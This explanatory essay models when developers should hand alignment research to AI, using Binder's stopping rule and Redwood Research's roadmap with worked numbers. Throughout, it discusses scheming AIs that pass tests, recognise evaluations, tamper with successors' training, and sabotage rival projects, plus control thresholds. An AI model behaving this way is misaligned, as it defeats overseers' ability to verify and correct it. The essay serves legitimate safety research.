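# When to hand alignment research to AI: expected-value and optimal-stopping models

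## The decision and the parts of a timing model

Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. AI companies give a growing share of this work to AI systems, and some expect to give them nearly all of it. A handoff is the point at which AI systems do nearly all alignment research, and the related strategic work, without humans checking it first. A developer that hands off early may put the research in the charge of a system with goals nobody intended, but waiting may let a less careful rival catch up or give something else time to go wrong. Timing models compare these risks to find a date for the handoff, or a rule for choosing one.

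Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a common version of the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). The developer first builds agents that can do empirical work, such as writing code and running experiments, and confirms that they have no hidden agenda. It then uses these agents to build the safety case for each new generation, automating more of the research each time. Once agents outperform humans at every relevant alignment task, the developer gives them primary responsibility for the research.

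Parts of this have already happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, uses "handoff" more broadly, to mean delegating all AI research and development, and divides it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI writes more than 90% of the code that enters the company's codebase. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decisions have been delegated least, and humans still set the broad directions and approve the consequential steps. But the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "led", meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level request under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% by August. Pistillo and colleagues report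 that companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

The main reason to hand alignment research to AI is speed. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, starts from the possibility that making superintelligence safe will take a lot of difficult work. If AI labour accelerates capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans probably run out of time. Carlsmith distinguishes handoff from an earlier milestone, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AIs that safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People may still supervise an alignment MVP, and its safety may depend on that supervision, but they play no meaningful role after a handoff. A good part of the gain in speed may therefore be available before the handoff, and a timing model should count only the rest as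 a benefit of handing off.

There is some evidence that AIs can do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train away ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. Their best methods could beat the one-shot ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and on average the agents passed the best human idea after six hours. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the humans could not. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the researchers add that their evaluations are only proxies for real misalignment, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. The study also covered only failures that had already been described,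 while a handoff would include ones that had not.

### Trust, decisions and degrees of deference

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a discussion draft from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. In a trust-handoff, people put AIs in a position where they could do enormous harm if they chose to, and rely on them not to. In a decision-handoff, people let AIs make the decisions. Humans may keep a formal veto, but the AIs' aims are a better guide to what happens next than the humans' aims. The draft compares this to a child king whose vizier runs the kingdom. A formal veto may give humans little control. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

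Developers will often trust AIs before letting them make decisions. Thousands of agents designing their own successors could do great harm well before anyone lets them set policy. A developer might also trust its AIs to be honest and obedient but still refuse to let them decide, much as a board might reject a perfectly honest chief executive whose attitude to risk differs from its own.

One commenter on the draft found the idea of a trust-handoff hard to define. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed them trust, and perhaps nobody will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust to AIs. This is a problem for timing models because a model with a single handoff date needs an event that defines the date. The day researchers stop checking AI work is observable, but the day the AIs could first do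 great harm is much harder to observe and may come earlier.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deference" and "handoff" interchangeably, and favours deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires. Deference is full when the developer relies on the AIs for everything and has no safeguards that would hold if the AIs were badly misaligned. Both conditions come in degrees, so deference can be partial. For example, a developer could keep weak safeguards and leave strategy to people while AIs take over the technical research. It could also defer task by task, trusting AI work on some problems and checking it on others. The essay predicts that task-by-task deference will matter well before full deference.

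*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a formal argument for caution about delegating every decision to an AI. Even when the human and the AI share values and face the same problems, the paper argues, full delegation requires "total trust", meaning that the human must defer completely to the AI's expectations. A handoff of alignment research would not delegate every decision, but it would include many that humans would find hard to check.

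### Scheming and what tests can show

An AI is scheming when it appears cooperative but covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some writers use the word only for AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Bowkis and colleagues use it for any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. This wider sense fits the handoff decision better because a hidden goal can corrupt research even if the goal doesn't involve power.

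Good behaviour is weak evidence against scheming because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, but nobody could have told which goal it had from its score while the coin stayed there. That agent wasn't hiding anything, whereas a schemer that can recognise a test also has a motive to pass it.

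Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which is called "evaluation awareness". METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Anthropic concedes that, in its own audits, choosing transcripts in which the model never mentions a test is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition. The AI Security Institute looked for research sabotage in three Anthropic models and found none, which is mildly encouraging, though the models could somewhat recognise its safety-relevant scenarios. The most worrying result that Pistillo and colleagues cite is that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately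 trained to be misaligned.

Passing a test may be only weak evidence that a system isn't scheming. As an invented example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its system is scheming. An honest system always passes a certain test, and a schemer passes it 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance of scheming is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.80), or 18.4%. Ten passes would lower it to about 8% if the tests were independent, but would leave it at 18.4% if a schemer that passes one test passes them all.

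Bowkis and colleagues think correlation of this kind is likely. Pieces of alignment research share methods and assumptions, and the AIs doing the research share weights and training data, so a developer that treats the findings as independent will be overconfident. Later work exposes such mistakes in most sciences, but an AI developer might learn that its safety assessment was too optimistic only by deploying a misaligned system.

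The risk at handoff, p, is the probability that a handoff made at a given moment ends in catastrophe. Scheming AIs contribute to this risk, but so do AIs with no hidden goals, because they can still produce bad research that looks good. Redwood Research guesses that, on the default path, AIs that are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent account for somewhat more of the risk than schemers do. For a careful developer with months to spare, it expects scheming to make up most of the remaining risk. A schemer in charge of research could also tamper with the training and testing of its successors, so that each generation is misaligned and more capable than the last. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", and it is a reason to model a bad handoff as a catastrophe rather than a setback.

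### Expected value, hazard and stopping

The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a good outcome scores 100 and a catastrophe scores 0, handing off today with p = 10% is worth 90. If a year of verification would cut p to 5%, waiting would be worth 95, provided nothing else could go wrong during the year. With a 4% chance of an outside catastrophe in that year, waiting is worth 0.96 × 0.95 × 100 = 91.2, and the developer should still wait. With a 6% chance, waiting is worth 89.3, and the developer should hand off now.

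Outside catastrophes can strike at any time, so modellers describe them with a hazard rate, which is the chance of the event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the event happens within the period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 11.3%. The probability is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. Modellers can also let the rate rise over time as rivals catch up.

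Discounting gives later benefits less weight. At a discount rate ρ of 3% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for e^(−0.3), or about 74%, of the same benefit today. Over three months the figure is 99.3%, so discounting at this rate barely affects the choice between handing off in March and in June.

A stopping rule specifies whether the developer should act now or wait, given what it knows so far. For example, the rule might be to hand off once the estimated risk has fallen to 5%. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every three months, the handoff happens in month six, just as it would if the developer had fixed that date in advance. But suppose that in month four an audit catches the system falsifying experiments, and the estimate jumps to 30%. Under the rule, the developer would postpone the handoff instead of keeping to month six as a fixed date would require. The 5% threshold here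 is arbitrary. An optimal stopping rule is the one with the highest expected value, and much of the work in a timing model goes into finding its threshold.

### From launching AI to handing off research

Every timing model needs five inputs, whether or not the modeller states them. Leaving out a term for learning, for instance, amounts to assuming that nothing worth waiting for will be learned. Most numerical models deal with when to launch advanced AI in general or how to pace it, so the table gives each input both for that decision and for handing over alignment research.

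| Input | Launch of advanced AI | Handoff of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of acting now | Chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe | Risk at handoff today, p0 |
| How fast that risk falls | Progress in safety research | Rate of risk reduction, r, from verification and safety work |
| Cost of waiting | Background dangers, plus deaths and lost benefits | Outside hazard, λ, and the loss of lead time over rivals |
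| What can be learned | How hard safety turns out to be | The same, plus test results on the system in question |
| What can be undone | Usually nothing | Some of it, while humans keep control |

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models when to launch superintelligence. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighs a launch risk that falls exponentially against a constant background risk of extinction. People who write about handoff itself mostly argue in words. An essay from Redwood Research comes close to a rule. If a developer must defer to AIs by some deadline, it should compare how much safety further human work would add to the handoff with what the AIs could do with the same time afterwards. The essay gives no formula for either, and its author is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that deference goes well.

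A substitution carries the numerical models over. In a simple launch model without discounting, the developer gets to date T without an outside catastrophe, launches, and succeeds with probability 1 − p(T). If success is worth V, the expected value of planning to launch at T is

V × e^(−λT) × (1 − p(T)).

For a handoff, T becomes the time spent on verification, and p(T) becomes the risk at handoff after that much verification. The outside hazard λ becomes the chance per month of a catastrophe that a successful handoff would have prevented. The algebra stays the same, but the timescale shrinks, often from years or decades to months, and λ now comes largely from other AI projects, hostile states and misuse.

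The substitution is weakest for V. Launch models assume that success ends the background danger, and Bostrom gives a reason to think it would. A superintelligence that works as intended could help people avoid wars, counter new bioweapons and stabilise the world in other ways. The AIs that take over alignment research, however, may be no more capable than top human experts, and they still have most of the job ahead of them. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, describes them as "still in a potentially difficult situation" after the handoff. They have to stay ahead of competitors while keeping each new generation aligned, or find a way to stall the competitors. The plan therefore has the company use most, but not all, of its lead before the handoff.

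One repair is to multiply the formula by q(L − T), the probability that the AIs finish the job in the time left out of a total lead L. If q is the same however much time is left, it scales every option equally and the best date is the same as in the launch model. If q rises with the time left, waiting also lowers the chance that the AIs finish, which λ does not account for. For example, suppose the lead is six months and p is 10% at month three and 6% at month five. Ignoring λ, month five is better in a launch model, with a 94% chance of success against 90%. But if the AIs would have a 95% chance of finishing in three months and an 85% chance in one, the overall chance of success is 85.5% for a handoff at month three and 79.9% at month five, so month three is better.

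The benefits of a handoff also come later than those of a launch. Bostrom counts the deaths of 170,000 people every day from disease, ageing and other causes as a reason not to delay a launch. A superintelligence might start saving some of these people soon after launch, but handing over alignment research saves nobody until the AIs have done much more work.

Launch models also usually treat the choice as final, but a handoff may be reversible, at least at first. Redwood Research argues against delaying a handoff much over failures that the developer is confident it would detect before they did serious harm, since humans and AIs could work in parallel while the developer judged whether to continue. That is reasonable for incompetence that shows up in the results, but it does not help much with scheming, where the AI tries to hide the failure until humans can no longer take the work back.

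## Binder's model: a one-time risk against a steady background risk

In a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, Damon Binder set out one of the simplest numerical models of when to deploy a superintelligent system. Binder has a doctorate in physics and studies existential risks at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The model weighs a launch risk that falls over time against a constant background risk. Its rule for when to deploy depends on only three numbers: the starting launch risk p0, the rate r at which that risk falls, and the background hazard λ.

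Binder distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, such as a world with nuclear weapons, and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Transition risk comes from leaving that condition. For example, a geoengineering project might permanently reduce the danger from climate change but could cause a catastrophe if engineers botch it. In a handoff, the state risk is the outside hazard λ and the transition risk is p, the risk at handoff.

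The model assumes that humanity can build a superintelligent system whenever it chooses. If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to maximise the probability of the good outcome. Binder points out that the first assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because if an attempt might simply fail with little lost, the chance of failure doesn't affect whether trying now is better than not trying. A handoff could fail this way if the AIs turned out to be useless and people took the work back.

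### Deriving the rule

Setting V to 1 in the simple launch formula gives the overall chance of success for a transition at time t:

W(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − p(t)).

To find out whether a little more waiting helps, differentiate:

W′(t) = e^(−λt) × [−p′(t) − λ(1 − p(t))].

Here p′ is the rate at which the transition risk changes, which is negative while safety work is succeeding, so −p′ is the gain from waiting. The loss is λ(1 − p), because an outside catastrophe costs something only in the cases where the transition would have gone well. Waiting pays as long as

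−p′/(1 − p) > λ.

Binder then assumes that the transition risk falls exponentially, so that p = p0·e^(−rt) and −p′ = rp. Waiting pays while rp > λ(1 − p), which rearranges to p > λ/(λ + r). The best moment to act is when the risk has fallen to

p = λ/(λ + r),

and setting p0·e^(−rt) equal to this threshold gives the date:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(λ + r)/λ].

If p0 is already at or below the threshold, the right time is now. The formula for the best launch date in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reduces to this one if a successful launch cuts mortality to zero.

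The threshold depends only on the ratio of r to λ, though the starting risk p0 affects how long it takes to reach it. A developer that starts at 60% risk and one that starts at 20% should act at the same level of risk, unless the second is already below it.

In Binder's example, the deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the background extinction rate is 0.1% a year. The threshold is then 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

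Individual actors may accept more risk. A government that fears a nuclear attack cares about its own survival as well as humanity's, so it will use a higher λ. If it used 1% a year, its threshold would be 9.1%. Binder infers that spreading a safety technique could increase existential risk, by bringing the risk from deployment below a selfish actor's threshold but not below humanity's. This doesn't quite follow from the model. If the technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, the government deploys at once. Without it, the government would have waited about 2.8 years and deployed at 9.1%, which is worse. The technique does harm only if something else would have happened in those years, such as a more cautious actor stepping in. The higher threshold is still a concern for handoffs, because a developer that counts losing its lead as a catastrophe will hand off at a higher risk than everyone else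 would want.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, discusses the same trade-off in words. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003% a year, so if they were the only other risks, a very long delay would be worthwhile. Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are a larger worry, at roughly 8% over the century by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates. McAleese suggests that if this total exceeds the risk from AI, speeding AI up might reduce risk overall. Binder's rule, however, compares annual changes in risk rather than totals. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.08% a year, far less than the one percentage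 point by which each year of waiting reduces the risk from AI.

### A handoff example

This example uses illustrative numbers, not estimates. Handing off today carries a risk of p0 = 40%, the outside hazard is λ = 3% a month, and verification lowers the handoff risk at r = 20% a month. That rate is continuous, so about 82% of the risk remains after one month. The outside hazard is 360 times Binder's, which would make sense only if rivals were close behind or powerful AI controlled by others were already dangerous.

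The developer should hand off when the risk falls to the threshold of 0.03/0.23, or about 13%. That takes (1/0.20) × ln(0.40 × 0.23/0.03), or about 5.6 months. At the start, waiting removes 8 percentage points of risk a month and adds 1.8. By month 5.6, both rates are 2.6 points a month.

Waiting this long raises the overall chance of success from 60% to 73.5%. Slightly more than half of the remaining risk comes from the wait, because there is a 15.5% chance of an outside catastrophe before the handoff. The handoff date doesn't need to be exact, since any date between month three and month nine gives at least a 71% chance of success.

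Changing only r gives the following results.

| Rate of risk reduction, r | Best wait | Risk at handoff | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a month | 1.3 months | 37.5% | 60.1% |
| 10% a month | 5.5 months | 23.1% | 65.2% |
| 20% a month | 5.6 months | 13.0% | 73.5% |
| 100% a month | 2.6 months | 2.9% | 89.7% |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour acting early. At 5% a month, waiting at first removes 2 points of risk a month, barely more than the 1.8 points the outside hazard adds. Below 4.5% a month, waiting isn't worthwhile. At 100% a month, the risk falls by almost two-thirds every month, and after 2.6 months too little remains to justify staying exposed to the outside hazard. The longest wait, about 5.8 months, comes when the rate of safety progress, r, is around 14% a month. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports the same pattern for launch dates.

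An early handoff date is therefore weak evidence of safety. The developer hands off early when progress is fast, because the system is nearly safe, but it also does so when progress is slow, despite a 37.5% risk of catastrophe, because waiting would hardly help. Many people would take the slow-progress result as a reason to look for a different plan, such as an agreement with rivals that lowers λ. The model can't be used to find one, because it only compares dates for a single way of handing off.

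The wait also has a limit that doesn't depend on r. A handoff today has a 60% chance of success. After 17 months, the chance of having escaped an outside catastrophe is also 60%, so by then even a perfectly safe handoff would be no better than handing off today. Binder argues more generally that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity should eventually deploy the system, however dangerous it is, because otherwise extinction is certain.

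### What happens when the assumptions fail

The rule depends on r, which a developer is unlikely to know. Suppose the developer in the example believes that r is 20% a month when it is really 5%. If it sticks to its planned date, it hands off in month 5.6 at a risk of 30%, and its overall chance of success is 59%, about a point below the best it could have done. If it instead waits for the risk to fall to 13%, it hands off after more than 22 months, and its chance of success drops to 44%. The 13% threshold is right only if r is 20%. On this model, a developer that finds safety work going slowly should accept a higher risk at handoff.

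The rate may not be constant either. McAleese notes that researchers solve the easy problems first, but also that their numbers grow and their experiments become more relevant as the final architecture gets closer. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out and that the risk falls by the same number of points each year. If it falls by one point a year and λ is below 1% a year, waiting is worthwhile until no transition risk is left, but with an exponential fall there is always some risk that isn't worth waiting to remove. In a handoff, the risk from scheming may hardly fall at all if the schemers pass every test, in which case an exponential curve would be too optimistic.

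A constant λ is convenient but not very plausible for a handoff. Redwood Research points out that there may be a substantial delay between the initial handoff and the first outside danger large enough to be catastrophic. If the hazard is close to zero for the first few months, waiting adds almost no risk in Binder's model, and the developer should use those months for verification.

A hazard that rises and then falls causes a different problem, because the rule can favour handing off too early. Suppose a developer's risk at handoff is 20% and falling at 20% a month. An international crisis raises λ to 8% a month for one month, then λ drops to 1%. During the crisis, the gain from waiting, measured as −p′/(1 − p), is 5% a month. This is less than 8%, so the rule favours handing off immediately, which succeeds 80% of the time. Waiting through the crisis and until the risk falls to 4.8% succeeds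 about 83% of the time.

Binder acknowledges in a footnote that the test is only local, meaning it covers a slightly later date but not every later date. A more elaborate model had a similar problem. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the economist Chad Jones's work on AI that raises both economic growth and existential risk, and added the option of pausing for safety research. In 2025 Houlden reported that the code behind the pause results had searched for local instead of global optima. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal in certain cases.

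The developer in Binder's model also learns nothing while it waits. The risk falls on a known schedule, so the developer can set the handoff date on the first day. Suppose the 40% in the example is an average, and the system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or a 75% risk. If the developer can't tell which, it should still wait 5.6 months, which gives it a 73.5% chance of success. If a free and perfect test revealed the risk, the developer would hand off immediately to the 5% system and wait about 8.7 months with the 75% system. Averaged over the two possible results, its chance of success would be 81%. Real tests are neither free nor perfect, particularly when the system is trying to pass them, so the benefit would be smaller.

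Binder's model assumes a single irreversible act, which describes a launch better than a handoff. Under the partial deference that Redwood Research describes, people would still make the strategic choices, and the handoff would happen in steps, each with its own date and a risk that falls at its own rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also uses a single launch event, and defends it as a simplification whose lessons should carry over to gradual deployment. That is reasonable if the steps are independent, but in alignment research they may not be, because AIs that already do the technical work could influence the tests people use to decide whether to hand over the rest. If the developer can undo some bad handoffs, p should cover only the failures it would notice too late, and the lower p0 makes the best handoff date earlier.

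Finally, Binder counts only survival. For a launch, this leaves out deaths during the wait, which are the main addition in Bostrom's extension, and economic growth. Neither omission matters much over a few months of verification. A more serious problem for handoffs is that the model treats every outside catastrophe as being as bad as a failed handoff. A rival that overtakes a careful developer might still manage its own handoff safely. If the outside catastrophes in the example were on average half as bad as handing research to a schemer, the threshold would fall by half, from 13% to 6.5%.

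## Dividing a short lead between checking and AI work

Binder's model leaves out the time that AIs need after a handoff to finish the job. If a developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, each month it spends on verification leaves less time for that work. The most detailed argument about handing off alignment research, rather than launching superintelligence, is mainly about how to divide such a lead between the two.

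Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny made the argument in February 2026, in Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen then included it in the alignment roadmap, a plan for a company that supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the main scenario of *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The roadmap assumes only that a company has the lead of 1 to 12 months mentioned earlier and is willing to slow down for several of those months. Greenblatt and Larsen think that even if a company follows the roadmap, the most likely result is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AIs.

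A post on the forum LessWrong later condensed both documents into a diagram of the company's choices. The company can spend its lead training stronger models, evaluating them or letting them work, and it also chooses how closely people oversee that work.

### Three uses for the lead

The company wants to keep the sum of two risks low. One is that it hands the research to scheming AIs, which get past whatever oversight remains and cause a catastrophe. The other is the outside risk, mainly from reckless rivals and rogue AIs elsewhere.

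Training stronger models lowers the outside risk, because they get more done in the time that remains. But stronger models are better at recognising tests and hiding their reasoning, and Greenblatt expects them to be more likely to have hidden goals. Training also takes months that could have gone to evaluation or to the AIs' own work.

Evaluation includes attacking the company's own safeguards, giving the AIs fake opportunities to misbehave, offering them rewards for revealing misalignment, studying their internal workings and retraining the model in response to the findings. This can lower the chance that the model is a schemer, but it doesn't make a schemer that gets through any less capable.

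After the handoff, the AIs work on the outside risk. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways the AIs might end it. They could find a cheap way to align powerful AI and give it to the company's competitors, or develop AI faster than those competitors. They could also push for regulation that stops the other projects, or sabotage those projects.

Close oversight might stop a schemer, but it makes the AIs wait while people work out what the AIs are doing. Whether the company has time for this depends on how much work there is. In the diagram's central case, a rival is three months away from AI that rapidly improves itself, and dealing with such AI safely would take 25 to 125 years of ordinary intellectual progress, or 100 to 500 times the lead. AIs might manage it by thinking 50 times as fast as people, working around the clock and running as 100,000 copies in place of 1,000 researchers. If people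 had to check everything, the AIs might speed the work up only tenfold, because checking difficult conceptual research is about as hard as doing it.

These numbers are guesses, and by the post's own account the range of 100 to 500 doesn't follow from anything. If the workload were only ten times the lead, the company might be able to keep close oversight and avoid a full handoff. The estimate also assumes that thinking is the bottleneck. If the research must wait for experiments or computing power, running more and faster copies of the AI will help less. Greenblatt expects the work of keeping AIs trustworthy to depend less on computing power than capabilities research does, which would make the speedup more plausible.

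### Where to stop training

The roadmap defines two capability thresholds. The minimum capability for handoff, or "Min-H", is the level of general ability at which a handoff would be viable if the AIs were also aligned. AIs at this level can automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements. A model can reach Min-H and still be a schemer, so reaching it is not in itself a reason to hand off.

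The maximum controllable capability, or "Max-C", is the highest level at which control still works at an acceptable cost. Control here means safeguards that should prevent a catastrophe even if the AI is scheming. Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to be higher than Min-H but are unsure.

By default, the company trains until it reaches Min-H and then pauses. It spends most of its remaining lead making the AIs trustworthy, then hands off to them without raising their general capability further. Pausing earlier would use up lead while the AIs were less useful for safety research, and findings about weaker models might not apply to the ones that take over. Pausing later would mean dealing with more capable potential schemers, even though the company already had AIs that could do the job. The argument assumes that control keeps the risk fairly low on the way to Min-H.

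Stopping at the right moment could be difficult. Larsen tentatively guesses, with 80% confidence, that AIs at Min-H would speed up AI research by a factor of 5 to 100. At the top of that range, a year of normal progress would take less than four days, so a company that was slow to notice it had reached the threshold could go far past it.

An earlier plan, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, gives similar advice to a fictional developer called Magma. Magma should scale aggressively until AI makes its software research more than about three times as fast, and until then spend most of its safety resources on preparation. After that, it might automate further scaling safely, join a long coordinated pause or give up competing. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider having a company give up competing. It would let rivals overtake it, put everything into safety research and offer those rivals the results.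 Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would agree to this.

The roadmap lists several exceptions to pausing at Min-H. A company with a large lead can pause earlier and still have enough time at Min-H. Poor security can also favour slowing down early. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the company's models and algorithms, they will slow down too, and the company loses little. Control might also fail before Min-H, though Greenblatt and Larsen would generally accept some of that risk to save time for preparing the handoff.

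Going beyond Min-H makes sense if the bottleneck in the research is the AIs' ability rather than people's capacity to understand it. Greenblatt and Larsen think human understanding is the more likely bottleneck. The company might also continue if it had a method that reliably prevented scheming in stronger models, or if it planned something other than a handoff. For example, it could use controlled AIs to develop emulations of human brains, which Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, would take a massive effort lasting three to five years. In the most desperate case, the company keeps training regardless of what its safety team thinks, and the team has to work on whatever model comes next.

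Redwood Research's essay mostly rejects speed as another reason to keep training. AIs at the minimum level might work 20 times as fast as people, and stronger ones 500 times. Greenblatt argues that this difference matters little if people need several months to make either kind safe. He also argues that the first AIs can decide for themselves whether to build faster successors. This is convincing only if the remaining work is fairly small. At 20 times human speed, five years of work takes three months, but 25 years of work takes 15 months, which is longer than any lead the roadmap considers. With the diagram's larger workloads, AIs at this speed would have to speed themselves up or find a way to lengthen the lead.

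A company that waits too long can also lose the option of handing off at Min-H. Suppose it has a six-month lead and its AIs need three months to finish the job. It checks them until the end of month four, when only two months remain and those AIs are too slow. It then spends a month training a model that could finish in one month. That leaves no time to check the new model, which is also more capable of scheming. If training overruns by two weeks, this model is too slow as well, and the company needs a stronger one. The diagram's author describes this spiral as a regime the company must avoid.

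One way to avoid it is to make weaker AIs good enough for a handoff. Greenblatt recommends improving their judgement, philosophical ability and research on questions whose answers are hard to check. Companies have less reason to work on these skills than on coding, because customers find them hard to measure. Improving them might also make AIs somewhat better at scheming, so it lowers the risk from scheming only if the company then stops at a smaller model. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's writers agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

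### A worked example

The company also has to decide how much time to give the AIs after the handoff. Greenblatt treats the effort of keeping each new generation trustworthy as a tax, which could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capabilities. The tax amounts to a number of months of lead, such as three. The AIs don't need all those months at the start if they can gain time later, for example by helping to negotiate agreements.

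To simplify the problem, Redwood Research suggests imagining a single large outside danger with a fixed deadline. The example below uses invented numbers to put this into a formula. The company already has AIs at Min-H and has L months until the deadline. It spends T months checking them and leaves L − T months for their work. The total risk is

R(T) = 0.3·e^(−0.4T) + 0.8·e^(−0.6(L−T)).

The first term is the risk from scheming. It starts at 30%, and checking lowers it at a continuous rate of 40% a month. The second is the outside risk, which is 80% if the AIs have no time to work and falls at a rate of 60% per month of AI work.

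As in Binder's model, the best date comes when waiting removes risk exactly as fast as it adds it:

0.12·e^(−0.4T) = 0.48·e^(−0.6(L−T)).

Taking logarithms gives

T = 0.6L − ln 4,

which is 0.6L − 1.39. If the result is negative, the company should hand off at once.

| Lead | Best checking time | Time left for the AIs | Total risk | Total risk with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 2.0 months | 54.1% | 54.1% |
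| 3 months | 0.4 months | 2.6 months | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| 6 months | 2.2 months | 3.8 months | 20.6% | 32.2% |
| 12 months | 5.8 months | 6.2 months | 4.9% | 30.1% |

Doubling the lead from three months to six makes the best checking time more than five times as long. With a short lead, almost all the time should go to the AIs' work, because the outside risk starts higher than the risk from scheming and falls faster. Beyond about 2.3 months, the company should put 60% of any extra lead into checking. The risk from scheming that it accepts at handoff also depends on the lead, falling from 25% with three months to 12% with six. In Binder's model, the threshold depends only on r and λ.

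With a six-month lead, handing off at any time between month one and month three and a half keeps the total risk to about 25% or less. After that, the risk climbs quickly, reaching 48% by month five. Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total because it counts cases in which both failures would have happened twice. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each failure instead changes the best handoff dates by less than a tenth of a month.

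With these numbers, AIs can do much less in a short time than Greenblatt expects. In the formula, one month of AI work leaves an outside risk of 44%. Greenblatt guesses that AIs with a good start have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate amount of lead, such as one month. A good start already rules out scheming and requires AIs wise enough to improve their successors, so his estimate is not the overall chance that a handoff goes well.

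Suppose instead that one month of AI work cuts the outside risk to 10%, which means raising the rate from 60% a month to about 208%. With a six-month lead, the company should then check for 4.0 months instead of 2.2, and the total risk is 7.3%. With a three-month lead, it should check for 1.5 months instead of 0.4. Greenblatt's advice to spend most of the lead before the handoff is right for the six-month lead with these numbers, but not with the first set. The company probably won't know which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and Greenblatt expects it to have to guess.

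In the same example, suppose that oversight removes the scheming risk completely but halves the speed at which AI work lowers the outside risk. With a six-month lead, the company could put the AIs to work under oversight at once, without the initial checking, and the total risk would be 13.2%, compared with 20.6% if it checked first and then handed off. If oversight cut the speed to a quarter, the risk would be 32.5%, and the handoff would be better. So giving up oversight makes sense only if oversight is very slow or fairly easy for a schemer to defeat. The diagram's author thinks it would be slow. At a tenth of the speed, the risk in the example would be 56%.

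Whether the company should hand off at the minimum capability also depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose it spends the first of its six months training a stronger model, which lowers the outside risk twice as fast. If the starting risk from scheming rises from 30% to 40%, the lowest total risk falls to 18.6%, so the extra training helps. If it rises to 50%, the lowest total risk is 22.0%, and the company should have stopped at Min-H. These figures assume that checking works as well on the stronger model as on the weaker one. Greenblatt and Larsen would expect it to work less well, which favours stopping at Min-H.

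Under the formula, a company with only two months does best to hand off immediately, at a risk of 54%. Greenblatt accepts this kind of conclusion in Redwood Research's essay, writing that the level of risk at which deferring beats the alternatives might eventually be extremely high, and that a company with little enough time might reasonably defer to AIs that are probably scheming. The formula counts a catastrophe next week as no worse than one at the deadline, although an early failure also removes the chance that something else would have saved the situation.

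### How much checking can achieve

The weakest part of the example may be its assumption that each month of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining risk from scheming. Commenters on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, an earlier proposal for handing off to AIs that then build and check their own successors, doubted that evaluation and retraining would reduce scheming so reliably.

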